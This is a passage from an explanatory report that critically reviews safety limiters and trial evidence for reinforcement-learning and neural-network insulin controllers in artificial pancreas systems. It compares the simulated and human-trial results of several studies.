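so a constraint of at most 4% holds. Each child, however, now has low glucose for 144 minutes a day instead of 58. More data would only make the analyst more certain that the average had improved.

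A designer can prevent this by setting a separate constraint for each group, but smaller groups have less data. If only 100 of the 1,000 days in the first example came from children, the allowance for uncertainty in their group would be 12 percentage points. Even a policy with no low glucose in the records would then fail a 10% limit for children. Splitting the groups further, for instance by kidney function, makes the problem worse.

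### Learned controllers with a limiter

An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control algorithm. Most current systems still require the patient to announce meals. Reinforcement learning could remove that burden, but it learns by trial and error. Some researchers therefore let a neural network propose each dose and then correct it with a fixed rule.

Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, multiply the proposed dose by

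$$c = n \times \frac{g_t}{112.517} \times \left(\frac{g_t}{g_{t-1}}\right)^2$$

where $g_t$ is the latest glucose reading, $g_{t-1}$ is the one before it, and 112.517 mg/dL is the value with the lowest risk on a clinical scale. The factor $n$ is 0.8 in the late evening, 0.6 in the first hours after midnight and 1 otherwise. If glucose is below 80 mg/dL, the pump stops.

For a reading of 90 after one of 95, the rule reduces a daytime dose to 72% of the proposed amount and a 1 a.m. dose to 43%. But when glucose is high, the rule increases the dose. A reading of 200 after one of 190 almost doubles it. A reading of 182 after one of 183 raises it by 60%, even if the patient took enough insulin half an hour ago. The rule has no term for insulin on board, and the network receives only the last hour of glucose readings. Zhao and colleagues describe a simulated day on which the pump stopped around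 dinner because earlier doses had been excessive.

The controller ran for 10 days on each of 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. The median time in the target range was 87.45%, and the median time below 70 mg/dL was 0.75%. The worst virtual patient spent 2.0% of the time below 70 mg/dL, and glucose almost never fell below 50 mg/dL. A conventional controller that was given meal information reached 76.53% in range, with 2.87% below 70 mg/dL.

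These results apply to controllers that had finished training. Each virtual patient needed a separate controller and more than 4,000 simulated days of training, about 11 years for a real patient. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that frequent treatment failures during that time would be intolerable, and that there is no theoretical proof that the controller makes correct decisions. Even if the 30 virtual patients were a random sample of real ones, the absence of dangerously low glucose among them would be compatible with a risk of almost 10% per patient.

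*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second neural network that predicts how glucose will respond to the proposed doses. The controller simulates 30 possible sequences of doses, discards those that lead to dangerous glucose values, and applies the first dose of the best remaining sequence. If it discards all of them, it falls back on the rule of Zhao and colleagues. The paper defines a dangerous value as below 54 mg/dL in one passage and as below 70 or above 250 mg/dL in another.

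The simulations cover only the next 30 minutes. In the earlier example, only a tenth of the insulin's effect appears in that time, so a dangerous dose could easily appear safe. Koller and colleagues' planning method avoids this problem by requiring every plan to end in a backup region.

The filter also starts only once the typical prediction error falls below 15 mg/dL, so it cannot protect a patient early in training. Even then, the error is almost as large as the gap between 70 and 54 mg/dL. Training took 400,000 five-minute steps for each virtual patient, or almost four years.

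Huang and colleagues compared the trained controller with a standard insulin regimen in ten virtual adults and ten virtual children. The standard regimen received the carbohydrate content of each meal as input.

| | Standard regimen | Learned controller with limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, time in range | 69.85% | 72.51% |
| Adults, time below 70 mg/dL | 0.95% | 1.62% |
| Children, time in range | 66.47% | 55.21% |
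| Children, time below 70 mg/dL | 7.95% | 3.21% |
| Children, time above 250 mg/dL | 4.62% | 15.76% |

Across both groups, the average time with low glucose falls from 4.45% to 2.4%, so the learned controller would satisfy a constraint on that average. But the adults' time with low glucose rises from about 14 to 23 minutes a day. The children spend less time with low glucose but more than three times as long above 250 mg/dL, which a constraint on low glucose would not cover.

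The adult figures need some caution because the published percentages for all glucose ranges add up to 103.5% for the standard regimen and 98.0% for the learned controller. These discrepancies are about as large as the reported improvement in the adults' time in range. The paper does not prove a probability of safety, so its case for the limiter depends on these simulations.

### Trials in people

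A neural network can also control insulin without learning from the patient. Kovatchev and colleagues (2024), in *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, trained a network to copy an established controller that predicts glucose with a mathematical model. According to the trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), earlier clinical trials had tested that controller, and the new trial's aim was to check whether the network version was safe and feasible.

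Veeva's registry entry, *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, lists 15 participants. Each used the network for one 18-hour session and the original controller for another, in random order, and everyone knew which was active. The sessions took place in a supervised hotel setting, according to the listing on trials.co. The participants were adults who normally used Control-IQ, a commercial system that the FDA has approved for people with type 1 diabetes aged two and older, according to Medical Xpress' *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study finds* (2024).

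According to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues' summary of the results, participants spent 86.1% of the time in range with the network and 87.5% with the original controller. They spent 1.9% of the time below 70 mg/dL with the network and 1.8% with the original controller. Over 18 hours, this amounts to about 15 fewer minutes in range and one more minute of low glucose with the network. The network used a sixth of the computation, which could make it easier to run on small devices.

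The time in range is close to the 87.45% that Zhao and colleagues reported, but the two results support different claims. Zhao's controller learned its strategy by trial and error on virtual patients, without information about meals. Kovatchev's network copied a controller that doctors had already tested in people, and its participants did not undergo any exploration. A trial of 15 people over 18 hours is far too small to measure the risk of a rare severe event.

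Researchers can check directly how closely a copied controller follows the original. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a later trial by Pryor and colleagues, in which six adults used a much smaller network for a week of everyday life. In a comparison on recorded data, 99% of the network's small insulin doses were within 0.0317 units of the original controller's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. For a patient whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit of insulin, a difference of 0.0317 units would change glucose by about 1.3 mg/dL.

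If the network sets a dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% is about three doses a day. A manufacturer could cap the difference between the two controllers for these doses too, but the patient's safety would still depend on the safety of the original controller.

Other human trials have tested software that adapts its dosing advice to the patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, a review of randomised trials, includes a crossover study by Avari and colleagues (2021) of PEPPER, a system that recommends mealtime insulin doses from similar past cases. There were two serious adverse events, both under the control condition, but participants felt they had low glucose more often with PEPPER. Two events are too few to show which condition was safer, and the participants' impression is a reason to measure low glucose directly in a larger trial.
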